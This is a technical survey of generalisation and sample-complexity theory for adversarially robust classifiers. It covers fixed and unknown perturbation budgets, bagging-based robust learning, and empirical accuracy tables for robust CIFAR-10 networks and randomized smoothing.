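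When both the budget and the weights are measured in the Euclidean norm, the factor involving d equals 1, so the bound does not depend on the dimension. With inputs and weights of length at most 1 and 10,000 examples, the complexity rises from 0.01 to at most 0.01 + 0.005ξ. When the budget is measured in the maximum norm and the weights in the Euclidean norm, the factor is √d. Yin and colleagues also proved a lower bound showing that a better proof could not remove this factor. The factor disappears if the learner limits the sum of the weights' absolute values instead of their Euclidean length.

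The effect of the √d factor depends on the length of the inputs. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so if they lie between 0 and 1, its Euclidean length can reach 55. For v = 1 and 10,000 examples, the ordinary term is then up to 0.55, and a budget of 8/255 adds less than 0.01. The factor becomes a problem if the inputs keep the same length as the dimension grows, because a change of ξ in every coordinate has length ξ√d, which eventually becomes much longer than the input.

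A learner can also avoid the extra term. If B is an upper bound on ‖w‖\* for the whole class, the learner can subtract the score budget ζ = Bξ from every margin. Because ζ is the same for every classifier, it does not help the class fit random signs, so the bound's capacity term no longer contains the budget. However, the bound is looser for classifiers whose dual norm is well below B.

### Finite perturbation sets and neural networks

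For classes with no convenient formula for the worst attack, the simplest case is an adversary with at most k possible replacements for each input. Attias, Kontorovich and Mansour (2018) showed in *Improved Generalization Bounds for Robust Learning* that on the order of V·k·log k/ε² examples are enough to come within ε of the best robust error in a class of VC dimension V. They later reduced the dependence on k to log k.

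A counting argument explains the logarithm. Whether a classifier is robust on m examples depends only on its labels at the mk possible replacements. A class of VC dimension V can label mk points in at most (emk/V)^V ways, so it has at most that many patterns of robust success and failure. The logarithm of this bound is V log(emk/V), which grows logarithmically with k. With V = 10, a thousandfold increase in k adds about 69 to the logarithm. But a ball contains infinitely many points, and the argument gives no finite bound when k is infinite.

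Neural networks are harder to analyze than linear classifiers because the worst attack has no formula. The standard proofs count how many weight matrices it takes to approximate every possible output of a layer on fixed inputs. Under attack the inputs are not fixed, because the worst perturbation depends on the weights of all layers, including later ones. According to *Bridging the Gap* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2024), earlier work either bounded a substitute for the robust loss or gave bounds with an extra factor of at least the square root of the network's width or of the input dimension.

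Xiao and colleagues removed these factors by requiring the approximating matrices to work for every input in the perturbation set at once. Consider a network with L layers and activation functions of Lipschitz constant 1. Let sₗ be the most by which layer l can stretch a vector and aₗ the sum of the absolute values of its weights. Up to logarithms and a confidence term, the gap between robust training error at margin θ and true robust error is at most

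( ũ · s₁s₂…s_L / (θ√m) ) · ( Σₗ (aₗ/sₗ)^(2/3) )^(3/2),

where ũ is the largest Euclidean length of an attacked training input. Replacing ũ with the length u of the clean inputs gives the bound for ordinary error that Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky had proved in 2017. The budget thus enters only through ũ, which is at most u + ξ for Euclidean budgets and u + ξ√d for budgets in the maximum norm. For CIFAR-10 images of length 55 and a budget of 8/255, the whole bound grows by about 3%.

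Xiao and colleagues conclude that robust and ordinary generalisation have nearly identical complexity. This is hard to reconcile with the large gaps people see in practice. Two upper bounds can match while the true gaps differ. Training on attacked examples may also lead to networks with larger norms, which would increase the bound.

Deng, Shen and Xiong (2026), in *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries*, use the number of parameters instead of norms. If all weights lie in a bounded range, the number of functions needed to approximate every network of a given design to within a distance r at every input grows like (1/r)^(P − H), where P is the number of parameters and H is the number of hidden units. H is subtracted because, for common activation functions, doubling a unit's incoming weights and halving its outgoing ones leaves the network's output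 unchanged.

This count carries over to attacks because if two networks differ by at most r at every input, their worst losses within any ball differ by at most a constant times r. The same list of functions therefore works for every radius, although Deng and colleagues use it to derive an error guarantee for only one radius at a time. That guarantee is also far from useful for networks of ordinary size. A network with 784 inputs, a single hidden layer of 100 units and one output has 78,601 parameters, and the subtraction lowers the exponent only to 78,501. With 60,000 training examples, the bound on the excess error is well above 1.

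### Where uniform convergence fails

Each of these results limits how well the class as a whole can fit patterns of robust success and failure. Montasser and colleagues proved that some classes have no such limit, even with the smallest possible VC dimension.

The construction starts with a list of input points, all labeled +1, whose perturbation balls do not overlap. The class contains one classifier for each subset of the list. That classifier predicts +1 everywhere except at one location inside the ball around each point in its subset, where it predicts −1. No two classifiers predict −1 at the same location.

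The VC dimension of this class is at most 1, because no two inputs can receive all four combinations of labels. If the two inputs are special locations of the same classifier, every classifier gives them equal labels. If they belong to different classifiers, no classifier labels both −1. However, a classifier fails under attack exactly on the points of its own subset, and every subset occurs, so the class can produce every pattern of robust success and failure on a list of any length.

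To turn this into a failure of learning, Montasser and colleagues take 3m points and keep only the classifiers that fail on exactly m of them. The true distribution is uniform over 2m of the points, chosen so that one classifier in the class is robust on all of them. A learner that must pick a classifier from the class sees m examples. Its choice will fail on m of the 3m points, and it can avoid failing on the points it has seen but has to guess about the rest. Some choice of the 2m points therefore gives an expected robust error of at least 1/4, and with probability at least 1/7 the error is above 1/8. Joining such classes for all values of m gives a single class of VC dimension 1 for which the same bounds hold at every sample size.

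The result applies to every proper learner, meaning one whose output must belong to the class. Proper learners include robust empirical risk minimisation (robust ERM), which picks the classifier for which a permitted change can cause misclassification on the fewest training examples. Adversarial training of neural networks approximates robust ERM.

Classifiers with isolated wrong points are artificial, but Bhattacharjee and colleagues showed that familiar classes can have the same problem. For linear classifiers whose boundary passes within a fixed distance of the origin, there are perturbation sets for which every proper learner fails. These sets are unions of many scattered pieces of a sphere, and the researchers consider them unlikely to represent anything practical. Robust ERM does work for linear classifiers when the perturbation sets are balls of fixed radius.

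Margin bounds avoid the failure because they don't rely on uniform convergence of the robust error. They count every clean example with a margin of at most ζ = Bξ as an error, whether or not an attack on it exists. A class could still produce every pattern of margins below and above ζ, but its Rademacher complexity would then be large, and the bound would be valid but too high to be useful.

### Voting before the attack

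The class that defeats proper learners is easy to learn if the learner may output a classifier outside the class. Only one classifier errs at each special location, so a majority vote among any three of them is correct at every point of every ball. Montasser and colleagues turned votes of this kind into a general method and proved that every class of finite VC dimension is robustly learnable, for any perturbation sets. But their bound on the number of examples could be exponential in V, and the method needed on the order of m^V runs of robust ERM. They asked whether linear dependence on V was possible and suggested bagging as one technique to consider.

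In August 2026 the answer turned out to be yes, and bagging does it. Bagging trains many classifiers on random resamples of the data and lets them vote. Montasser (2026), in *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity*, uses this version:

1. Choose a number t at random between m/4 and m − 1.
2. Draw t examples, with replacement, from the first t training examples.
3. Run robust ERM on this resample.
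4. Repeat the first three steps N times, and output the majority vote of the N classifiers.

Suppose that some classifier in the class has zero robust error. Then with probability at least 1 − δ the robust error of the vote is at most a constant times

V/m + log(1/δ)/m.

This holds for every perturbation set, and the bound includes neither the budget nor the input dimension. If no classifier in the class is perfect, a related method's robust error exceeds the best robust error by at most about √(V log²(m)/m) plus a confidence term. The proof multiplies V/m by 448 and by another, unspecified constant, so the theorem gives a rate of growth but no specific number to quote.

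The idea behind the proof is to exchange a maximum and an average. Let f be the classifier that robust ERM returns for a random sample. There are two ways to measure how vulnerable such classifiers are:

- For a fixed example, take the chance that f is wrong at *some* permitted x′. The adversary sees the classifier and then picks x′. Averaged over examples, this is the robust error of a single classifier, and it can stay constant however large m is.
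- For each fixed x′, take the chance that f is wrong at x′, and then take the largest of these chances over all permitted x′. Here the adversary has to pick x′ before seeing which classifier comes out. Averaged over examples, this falls like V/m, up to a logarithm.

The construction of Montasser and colleagues shows that a classifier can be far more likely to fail somewhere in a ball than at any particular location in it. With 30 points and classifiers that each fail on 10 of them, the class has about 30 million members. A randomly chosen member fails somewhere in a given ball with probability 1/3, but at any particular location with probability at most one in 30 million.

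Montasser proves the second statement by fixing a rule that assigns one permitted replacement to each input. This turns robust learning into ordinary learning on the replaced inputs, with a VC dimension of at most V. Robust ERM makes no mistakes on the replaced training examples, because it makes none on any permitted change of them. Classical theory then bounds the average error by a multiple of V/m, up to a logarithm. The bound holds for every rule that does not depend on the training sample, including the one that picks the worst x′ for each input. A rule that picked the worst x′ for a single classifier would depend on the sample, because the learner uses the sample to choose the classifier.

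A majority vote is wrong at x′ only if at least half of the voters are wrong there. By the second statement, few examples have a permitted x′ at which that many are wrong. The remaining steps are needed because the learner has only one sample. A resample misses any given example with probability at least about 1/e, so the voters trained without that example can stand in for voters trained on independent data.

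The number of voters depends on a second measure of the class, its dual VC dimension V\*. This is the size of the largest set of classifiers for which, however the set is divided into two groups, some input gets one label from every classifier in the first group and the other label from every classifier in the second. On the order of V\* + log(1/δ) voters are enough. For linear classifiers V\* is about as large as V, but for some classes it reaches 2^(V+1) − 1, which is 2,047 for V = 10.

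Montasser also proved that this many runs are necessary in general. For every V there are classes on which any learner that runs robust ERM fewer than V\* times has a robust error above 1/5 with probability at least 1/3, no matter how many examples it has. With fewer than V\* classifiers, there are always two inputs that need opposite labels but get the same label from each classifier. The construction relabels inputs at random, so the learner can't tell which input needs which label. In ordinary learning, by contrast, a vote of three classifiers achieves the best possible rate.

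### Competing with a slightly larger ball

Before 2026, one way around the failure of proper learning was tolerant robust learning, in which the adversary has budget ξ but the learner only has to match the best error that the class achieves against a larger budget, such as (1 + α)ξ. The gap between the two budgets lets a learner replace the infinite ball with a finite set of points, because a classifier that is robust on the larger ball is constant in a small neighbourhood of every point in the smaller one.

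The number of points in such a set grows exponentially with the dimension, and the sample size depends on the logarithm of that number. The best earlier bound, by Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner, was on the order of V·(log V + d·log(1 + 1/α))/ε examples for robust error ε, up to further logarithms. In 3,072 dimensions and with a tolerance of α = 0.1, the term in brackets is above 7,000. Montasser's theorem removes the dependence on d and α, reducing the bound to V/ε. It also removes the need for the tolerance, because it compares the learner with the best classifier at the original budget. The bound for adversaries with k possible replacements likewise loses its factor of log k.

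Tolerance is still useful when the learner wants a single classifier instead of a vote. Bhattacharjee and colleagues showed that a tolerant variant of robust ERM succeeds for any perturbation sets if every input lies in some ball on which the classifier is constant. Its sample size grows like V·d/ε², up to logarithmic factors. This method needs more examples and meets a weaker target, but it avoids the vote, which takes up to V\* training runs and must be evaluated at every prediction.

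### When the true label can change inside the ball

All the results so far judge a classifier by the label of the original input. An attacked image of a cat should still come out as a cat, however large the change. This is the constant-in-the-ball definition of robustness. The exact-in-the-ball definition instead asks the classifier to agree with the true label of the *perturbed* input. If c is the function that gives the true labels, a classifier h fails on x if

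- some permitted x′ has h(x′) ≠ c(x), under the constant-in-the-ball definition;
- some permitted x′ has h(x′) ≠ c(x′), under the exact-in-the-ball definition.

Under the exact definition, the number of samples needed can grow exponentially with the budget. Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues (2022), in *Sample Complexity Bounds for Robustly Learning Decision Lists against Evasion Attacks*, study inputs of d bits and an adversary who may flip up to ξ of them. The true label is 1 if certain bits are all 1, and 0 otherwise. Such rules, called monotone conjunctions, are among the simplest, and learning them without an adversary takes on the order of d examples. Learning them robustly takes at least 2^(κξ) examples for any κ below 2 once d is large enough, even if all inputs are equally likely. With κ close to 2, each additional bit of budget multiplies this lower bound by almost four.

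The proof uses two rules that a learner cannot tell apart. For ξ = 10, one rule depends on 20 of the bits and the other on a different 20. Each labels about one input in a million 1. In a sample of 131,072 inputs, there is a 78% probability that both rules label everything 0, in which case the sample doesn't show which rule is true. But about 59% of all inputs have at least ten 1s among the second rule's 20 bits. The adversary can flip the 0s among those bits, at most ten, to reach an input that the second rule labels 1 and the first still labels 0. Any prediction there is wrong under one of the rules, so the learner's robust error is at least 29% for one of them.

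Under the constant-in-the-ball definition, the same problem is trivial. A classifier that always predicts 0 is wrong only when the original input has the label 1, which happens about once in a million at any budget. The results differ because a larger budget has a different effect under each definition. With exact labels, it lets the adversary move inputs into regions that the training data almost never reach, and the classifier has to be right there too. With constant labels, it shrinks the set of classifiers that can do well. In the extreme case where the adversary can turn any input into any other, only the two constant classifiers need considering. Montasser and colleagues point out that, if one of these two classifiers is perfect, a single example is enough to choose between them, even when the class contains every possible function. Under the exact definition, the learner would have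 to know the true label of every input.

Gourdeau (2023), in *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks*, proves that without assumptions about the distribution, exact-in-the-ball learning is impossible for every non-trivial class, even if the adversary can flip only one bit. Positive results therefore assume that neighbouring inputs have similar probabilities. Gourdeau and colleagues show that, under this assumption, the sample size for decision lists, which are chains of if-then rules with conditions of limited length, is polynomial in d when the adversary can flip log d bits. The polynomial has a high degree, of order 32 when each condition tests a single bit and inputs are uniformly distributed.

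If the true label never changes within the budget, the two definitions agree. That condition is plausible for small changes to photographs of cats and ships, but less plausible for handwritten digits, where a few strokes turn some 3s into 8s. The robust error R(h, ξ) follows the constant-in-the-ball definition, so it counts correct answers as errors when the budget is large enough to change an input's true label. A guarantee for every budget in a range is therefore meaningful only for budgets too small to change true labels.

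All of these sample sizes, under either definition, are for a perturbation set chosen before learning begins. In the bounds for linear classifiers and networks, ξ is part of the loss whose average has to converge. For bagging, the set also shapes the classifier, because robust ERM checks the changes in that set during training. A vote trained for ξ = 0.1 has no guarantee at 0.2, and a user who wants one has to train again. Work on unknown perturbation sets, which began in 2021, drops the assumption that the set is known. The 2024 theorem of Bertolace and colleagues keeps one trained classifier and lets the budget vary.

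## 2021 to 2026: learning when the budget is not known in advance

An all-budget bound gives valid error levels for a trained classifier at every budget. It does not guarantee that the classifier's robust error is close to the best possible at each one. For some problems no single classifier achieves this, so a learner who does not know the adversary's budget may be unable to find one even with unlimited data.

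### Two classifiers whose errors cross

Suppose every input has two features. The first is 0.1 for positive examples and −0.1 for negative ones, so its sign always matches the label. The second is either 1 or −1 and matches the label 90% of the time. The adversary can change each feature by up to ξ. One classifier uses the first feature as its score, and the other uses the second.

The first classifier has a robust error of 0 at every budget below 0.1. At budgets of 0.1 or more, its robust error is 1, because the adversary can move every score to zero or beyond. The second has a robust error of 0.1 at every budget below 1. So the first classifier is better at ξ = 0.05, and the second is much better at ξ = 0.5.

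A more complicated classifier cannot combine their strengths. To make no errors at budget 0.05, it must label all four possible inputs correctly. But each input has a neighbour at distance 0.2 that has the opposite label and differs only in the first feature, so an adversary with a budget of 0.2 can make this classifier wrong on every example. To reach an error of 0.1 at budget 0.5, a classifier must give both inputs in each such pair the same label, which makes it wrong on one example in ten even without an attack. If the budget could be anything below 1, the second classifier is safer, because its error is never more than 0.1 above the best possible.

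### Learning from attacks

*Simplifying Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Tolerance* (2025) describes the usual assumption of a known perturbation set as a major drawback, because a real learner cannot know the set. Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2021) dropped the assumption in *Adversarially Robust Learning with Unknown Perturbation Sets*. Training examples are unperturbed and look the same whatever the adversary can do, so the learner has to get information about the set from attacks.

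The most informative source is a perfect attack oracle. The learner submits a classifier and a labelled example, and the oracle either confirms that no permitted change causes a mistake or returns one that does. The simplest method combines this oracle with an online learner, an algorithm that sees examples one at a time and updates its classifier after each mistake. The method queries the oracle about the current classifier on each training example in turn. When the oracle returns an attack, the online learner updates on the attacked input with its correct label. The method stops after a full pass through the training set without a successful attack.

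How long this takes depends on the Littlestone dimension of the class, written Lit here. It is the largest number of mistakes that an opponent can force on the best online learner when some classifier in the class fits all the examples. For 1,000 thresholds on a line it is about 10, because the learner can halve the remaining range with each mistake. For all thresholds on the real line it is infinite, although their VC dimension is 1.

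The table gives the results for the case in which some classifier in the class makes no errors against the adversary. As before, V is the VC dimension and V\* is the dual VC dimension. The table omits all constants, and the second row also omits some logarithms.

| Source of attacks | Guarantee | Training examples | Queries or attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect oracle, simple method | robust error at most ε | (Lit + log(1/δ))/ε | Lit per training example |
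| Perfect oracle, voting method | robust error at most ε | (V·V\*² + log(1/δ))/ε | Lit times an exponential in V²V\*² |
| Imperfect attacker during training | error at most ε against this attacker | Lit·log(Lit/δ)/ε | Lit·log(Lit/δ)/ε |
| Real attacker after release | a limit on successful attacks | none | at most Lit successes |

The voting method runs the simple method on many small subsamples and combines the results. It needs fewer examples when Lit is large, but far more queries. Montasser's 2026 theorem on bagging reduces the exponential factor to a polynomial in V and V\*, still multiplied by Lit. If no classifier in the class is perfect, one method by Montasser and colleagues gets within ε of *twice* the best robust error with about m² queries. Their method for getting within ε of the best robust error can take 2^m · Lit queries, which is impractical for any realistic sample size.

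The number of queries must depend to some extent on Lit. If a class contains n thresholds, there is a distribution on which every learner needs at least ½ log₂(n − 1) queries against some perturbation set, even if the learner knows the distribution exactly. The proof builds a different perturbation set from each threshold, so the learner has to search for the right one. A class with infinite Lit contains arbitrarily many thresholds, so no finite number of queries is always enough. A learner with a perfect oracle and no other knowledge of the adversary can therefore learn a class exactly when its Lit is finite.

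Knowing the perturbation set makes a large difference. Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026), in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*, prove that for any known set, on the order of (V + log(1/δ))/ε examples are enough if some classifier is perfect, and (V + log(1/δ))/ε² are enough otherwise. Both rates match those for ordinary learning, so in the worst case over distributions, robustness to a known set takes no more examples than ordinary accuracy, up to a constant.

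A perfect oracle is usually too hard to compute, and practical attacks sometimes miss a change that would fool the classifier. A learner with an imperfect attacker can keep each classifier until an attack succeeds, then update, and output the first classifier that survives enough attacks in a row. A classifier that fails against this attacker more than 1% of the time has less than a 0.5% chance of surviving 537 attacks on fresh examples. If Lit is 10, the learner goes through at most 11 classifiers, so about 5,900 attacks are enough for δ = 0.05. The guarantee does not extend to a stronger attacker.

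If a learner can keep updating after release and is shown every successful attack with its correct label, an attacker can succeed at most Lit times in total, however it changes its methods. The bound again requires that some classifier in the class be perfect against the attacker. *Robust Online Learning* (Ashkezari, 2026) studies a harder game in which the adversary also chooses the clean examples, and it covers the case where the learner has only a prior on the permitted changes.

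### When the possible sets are nested

A learner who is unsure only about the budget knows much more than this theory assumes. *Adversarially Robust Learning with Uncertain Perturbation Sets* (Lechner, Pathak and Urner, 2023) considers learners who know a family of perturbation sets that contains the true one. Its main condition is that the family is totally ordered. One member counts as smaller than another if every classifier in the class that changes its prediction somewhere in the smaller set around an input also does so somewhere in the larger set, and any two members must be comparable in this way. Balls of growing radius in one norm satisfy this condition because they are nested. The radius may also differ between inputs, as long as one of any two members has balls at least as large at every input.

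If some classifier in the class is perfect at the true budget, the learner needs no oracle. On the order of V · 2^V · log(1/δ)/ε examples are enough, and this bound does not depend on Lit. Thresholds on the real line are learnable against balls of unknown radius, though not against completely unknown perturbation sets.

The learner looks for ξ̂, the largest budget at which some classifier in the class correctly labels every permitted perturbation of every training example. A classifier that is perfect at the true budget ξ₀ makes no mistakes on the sample at that budget, so ξ̂ is at least ξ₀. The classifier that fits the sample at ξ̂ therefore also fits it at ξ₀, even though the learner never finds out ξ₀. If there are 256 possible budgets, binary search finds ξ̂ in about eight runs of robust ERM.

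A classifier that fits the sample robustly can still fail on fresh examples, as the 2019 construction for proper learners showed. Lechner and colleagues therefore apply the rule to small subsamples and use boosting to combine the resulting classifiers into a vote. A small number of training examples then determines the vote, which limits how far its error on fresh examples can exceed its error on the sample. The argument about ξ̂ works on each subsample because a classifier that is perfect at ξ₀ fits every subsample.

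The problem is even simpler when the budget has a known upper limit. Robust error never rises as the budget shrinks, so a classifier that is perfect at the largest budget is also perfect at every smaller one. If such a classifier exists, the learner can train for the largest budget and ignore the rest.

### When no classifier is perfect at the true budget

When no classifier is perfect, fitting the largest possible budget can return a classifier with high error at the true budget. In the example with two features, the learner gets the same kind of sample whether the true budget is 0.05 or 0.5. Once the sample contains an example on which the second feature is wrong, the largest budget that any classifier fits is just below 0.1, and the rule returns the first classifier. This classifier makes no mistakes at 0.05 but fails on every example at 0.5. Training for 0.5 instead gives the second classifier,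 which makes mistakes on 10% of examples at 0.05.

Monotonicity limits the excess error at smaller budgets that comes from training for the largest one. If the best robust error at the largest budget is e, the classifier that attains it has a robust error of at most e at every smaller budget, so it is never more than e above the best possible error there. In the example e is 0.1, which may be acceptable, but 0.3 would be much less reassuring.

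Lechner and colleagues prove that more data cannot solve the problem, with an example on three inputs a, b and c. Input a is positive and occurs with probability 1/4, c is negative and occurs with probability 3/4, and b never occurs without an attack. Under the smaller perturbation set, the adversary can turn a into b. Under the larger one, it can turn c into b as well. The only open question is how to label b:

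| Label of b | Robust error, smaller set | Robust error, larger set |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 0 | 3/4 |
| Negative | 1/4 | 1/4 |

Samples contain only a and c and are the same in both cases. If the learner labels b positive, its error is 1/2 above the best possible when the larger set is the true one. If it labels b negative, its error is 1/4 above the best possible when the smaller set is the true one. Choosing the label at random helps a little, but the expected excess error is still at least 1/6 in one of the two cases.

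A perfect attack oracle fixes this for nested families because it lets the learner find out how large the true budget is. The learner lists all subsets of the training sample that some classifier fits perfectly at some budget, sorted by the largest such budget. It then tests a subset's classifier by querying the oracle on each example in the subset, which shows whether the true budget is larger or smaller than the subset's budget. There are at most 2^m subsets, so a binary search takes about m steps of at most m queries each. The learner then takes the largest subset that fits at the true budget or above, and continues as in the case with a perfect classifier. It now needs on the order of V · 2^V · log(1/δ)/ε² examples. With 1,000 training examples, a million queries are enough, but the list could have 2^1000 entries, so the algorithm is impractical and the result limits only the number of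 examples and queries.

### When the norm is uncertain too

Balls in different norms are generally not nested. If the possible perturbation sets form k nested families, such as the balls of every radius in each of four norms, the learner can train one classifier per family and combine them using a perfect attack oracle. This requires that some classifier be perfect against the true perturbation set.

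Without an oracle, learning can fail even with only two nested families. In another example from Lechner and colleagues, positive examples lie at −3 on a line and negative ones at 3, in equal numbers, and the classifier is a threshold. The threshold has to be at 1 if the adversary can move positive examples by 4 and negative ones by 2, and at −1 if these distances are swapped. The learner cannot tell from samples which case holds, and the wrong threshold has a robust error of one half.

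The learner can avoid this dilemma with a classifier that may abstain on perturbed inputs without penalty. In the example, the classifier abstains between −1 and 1. In general, the learner trains one classifier per family and answers only where all of them agree. This method needs no oracle if some classifier is perfect against the true set, but the number of examples it needs grows with k².

### What robustness costs trained networks

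Trained image networks are far from the favourable case for learning, in which a classifier has no robust error at the largest budget. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compares 186 robust models from a public catalogue, the newest from 2024, with ordinary ones. The catalogue measures robust accuracy with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. The most robust CIFAR-10 model is right on 75.3% of images at a maximum-norm budget of 8/255, and the most robust ImageNet model on 62.1% at 4/255. The e in the argument above is therefore about 0.25 for the first and 0.38 for the second, so training for the largest budget could considerably reduce accuracy at smaller ones.

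Robust training does lower accuracy when there is no attack. The 98 CIFAR-10 models with a budget of 8/255 average 87.5% on clean images, 12 points below the best ordinary model. They average about 7.6 points below ordinary networks of the same or a similar design, though this figure is rougher because Bunzel had to use a related design for more than half the models. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, the losses are 29.5 points against the best ordinary model and 17.5 against similar networks. The most robust CIFAR-10 model reaches 93.6% on clean images, so the loss has shrunk, but this model is still 5.9 points below the best ordinary one.

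Tsipras and colleagues argued in 2019, in work that Bunzel cites, that this trade-off is inherent and not just a product of poor training. It is inherent in the two-feature example, because a large budget turns positive examples into real negative ones. This explanation is weaker for photographs. People can still recognise the images at a budget of 8/255, so much better classifiers should exist, and at least part of the trade-off probably comes from the networks and the training data.

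Clean accuracy falls as the training budget grows. *SORA* (2026) tests a fast method of adversarial training on CIFAR-10 and reports clean accuracy of 87.9% for a training budget of 4/255, 79.9% for 8/255 and 67.7% for 16/255. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) shows that medical images also contain features like the first one in the example. Networks that learned only from fragile features did much better than chance on ordinary test images. Robust networks did slightly worse on these images when their training budget was 8/255 instead of 4/255.

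### Networks away from their training budget

In 2020, *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* found that the robust error curves of small CIFAR-10 networks can cross as the perturbation budget changes. Adversarial training had a lower robust error than a rival method at a budget of 1/255 (38% against 43%) but a higher one at 8/255 (92% against 73%). The paper also reviewed 22 recent conference papers, more than half of which gave results for only one budget.

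Current networks show the same pattern. In *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026), a network trained for a budget of 0.1 was right on 73.0% of test examples at that budget but on only 8.4% at 0.2. In *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels*, Hou and Liu (2026) trained a separate ResNet-18 network on CIFAR-10 for each of five budgets and tested each network at every budget. They also built a single network for the whole range. The table gives the accuracy under AutoAttack.

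| Training budget | No attack | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.1% | 27.8% | 2.2% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| 1/255 | 93.1% | 83.7% | 71.3% | 41.1% | 7.1% |
| 2/255 | 91.1% | 82.9% | 75.0% | 51.7% | 18.0% |
| 4/255 | 88.5% | 80.6% | 74.2% | 56.1% | 26.8% |
| 8/255 | 84.1% | 74.3% | 68.1% | 57.0% | 31.3% |
| Single network | 93.9% | 84.3% | 73.9% | 54.7% | 25.3% |

Among the five separate networks, the one trained for a given test budget is the best at that budget, except at 4/255, where the network trained for 8/255 is slightly ahead. Underestimating the budget reduces accuracy more than overestimating it does. The network trained for 1/255 is 24 points behind the best at 8/255, while the one trained for 8/255 is 9 points behind the best at 1/255.

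The single network takes the budget as an extra input. A small added component, which increases the number of parameters by 4.6%, turns the budget into a scale and a shift for each channel of the network's internal features. Training draws budgets at random, with extra weight on zero. The network comes close to the best specialist at the three smaller budgets but trails it by 6 points at 8/255, or by 13 with a larger network design. Hou and Liu's claim that their model matches or surpasses a set of specialists largely holds under a weaker attack, where it leads at 8/255 by 45.2% to 43.1%, but not under AutoAttack.

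The network also avoids the problem of crossing errors only because someone supplies the budget. In the two-feature example, such a network could use the first feature when the declared budget is 0.05 and the second when it is 0.5. An attacker has no reason to declare its budget, and a wrong setting lowers accuracy. Under the weaker attack, accuracy at 8/255 falls from 45.2% to 11.7% if the network is set for no attack. If it is always set to 8/255, its accuracy on clean images falls from 93.9% to 87.4%. Hou and Liu leave the detection of an unknown budget to future work.

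Training with random budgets also works without the extra input, but the result is a compromise. Under the weaker attack, an ordinary ResNet-18 trained this way reaches 87.6% accuracy on clean images and 39.2% at 8/255, compared with 84.1% and 43.1% for the model trained only for 8/255.

### Choosing the noise for each input

Certified accuracy involves a similar conflict. Randomised smoothing classifies many copies of an input, each with random Gaussian noise added, and takes the most common prediction. The certified Euclidean budget is proportional to the standard deviation σ of the noise and grows with the share of noisy copies that agree. More noise can therefore certify larger budgets, but it makes the images harder to classify. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) reports the following certified accuracies on CIFAR-10.

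| Noise σ | ξ = 0 | ξ = 0.5 | ξ = 0.75 | ξ = 1.25 | ξ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 86.6% | 57.0% | 35.3% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 73.5% | 49.5% | 38.2% | 19.5% | 0% |
| 1.0 | 48.0% | 32.2% | 25.2% | 14.5% | 4.9% |
| Chosen for each input | 70.5% | 45.3% | 34.2% | 17.8% | 6.7% |

The zeros follow from the method. Sun and colleagues use 10,000 noisy copies of each input, and even when all the copies get the same label, the method certifies a budget of only about 3.2σ, which is 0.8 for σ = 0.25.

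In the last row, a second smoothed network picks one of the three noise levels for each input. An attack could also change this choice, so the certified budget is the smaller of the budgets certified for the noise choice and for the prediction. Unlike Hou and Liu's network, this classifier does not need to be given the adversary's budget. It takes about 60% more computation than ordinary smoothing and has nonzero certified accuracy over the whole range in the table. But it is the best option only at ξ = 2, and its accuracy on clean images is 16 points lower than with the lowest noise level.

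## 2024: a bound for all budgets, and its proof

In March 2024 Bertolace and colleagues published an all-budget bound for trained classifiers, which they presented at the IEEE Conference on Decision and Control later that year. Their proof uses the geometric grid from the margin bounds but applies it to adversarial budgets instead of margin levels, and one step fails as a result. The bound is still correct for most classes of practical interest, including linear and kernel classifiers with bounded weights, but the proof needs a small change.

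### The theorem

The theorem measures the adversary's power by the score budget ζ = Bξ. It allows the adversary to replace x with any input x′ whose score is within ζ of the original score, however far away x′ is. The corresponding error is

R_ζ(h) = P( some x′ with |h(x′) − h(x)| ≤ ζ has y·h(x′) ≤ 0 ).

An input change of size ξ moves the score by at most ζ, so this adversary can do everything that an adversary with budget ξ can do. Hence R(h, ξ) ≤ R_ζ(h). A replacement can succeed only if the example's margin is at most ζ. If some input has a score of exactly zero, the adversary can defeat every such example by substituting that input, so R_ζ(h) equals the probability that the margin is at most ζ.

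In place of the ramp loss, Bertolace and colleagues use

ℓ_ζ(u) = max(0, 2 − u/ζ).

This loss is 1 at a margin of ζ, larger below that, and 0 from 2ζ onwards. With ζ = 0.2, an example with margin 0.3 has a loss of 0.5. Every example that the adversary can defeat has a loss of at least 1, so the expected loss is at least R_ζ(h).

Let H be a class of scoring functions with finite Lipschitz constants, and fix one score budget ζ in advance. The first half of the theorem is a fixed-budget bound. With probability at least 1 − δ, every h in H satisfies

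R_ζ(h) ≤ (1/m) Σᵢ ℓ_ζ(yᵢh(xᵢ)) + (2/ζ) ℜₘ(H) + √( log(1/δ) / (2m) ).

For the all-budget bound, the learner instead fixes the largest score budget of interest, r > 0, and a grid ratio γ > 1. Then with probability at least 1 − δ, every h in H and every ζ in (0, r] satisfy

R_ζ(h) ≤ (1/m) Σᵢ ℓ_ζ(yᵢh(xᵢ)) + (2γ/ζ) ℜₘ(H) + √( log log_γ(γr/ζ) / m ) + √( log(2/δ) / (2m) ).

The capacity term has grown by a factor of γ, 1/δ has become 2/δ, and there is a log-log term, which is zero at ζ = r and increases slowly as ζ shrinks. To use the bound, the learner multiplies the chosen input budget by B and substitutes the result for ζ. If B = 2 and r = 1, the bound covers all input budgets up to 0.5.

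Bertolace and colleagues write that after training, the learner can "confidently assert its performance" against a range of adversaries, and that the effect on the sample size is small. But the asserted error can still be high. A large ζ raises the training loss, because more examples have margins below 2ζ, and a small ζ raises the capacity term.

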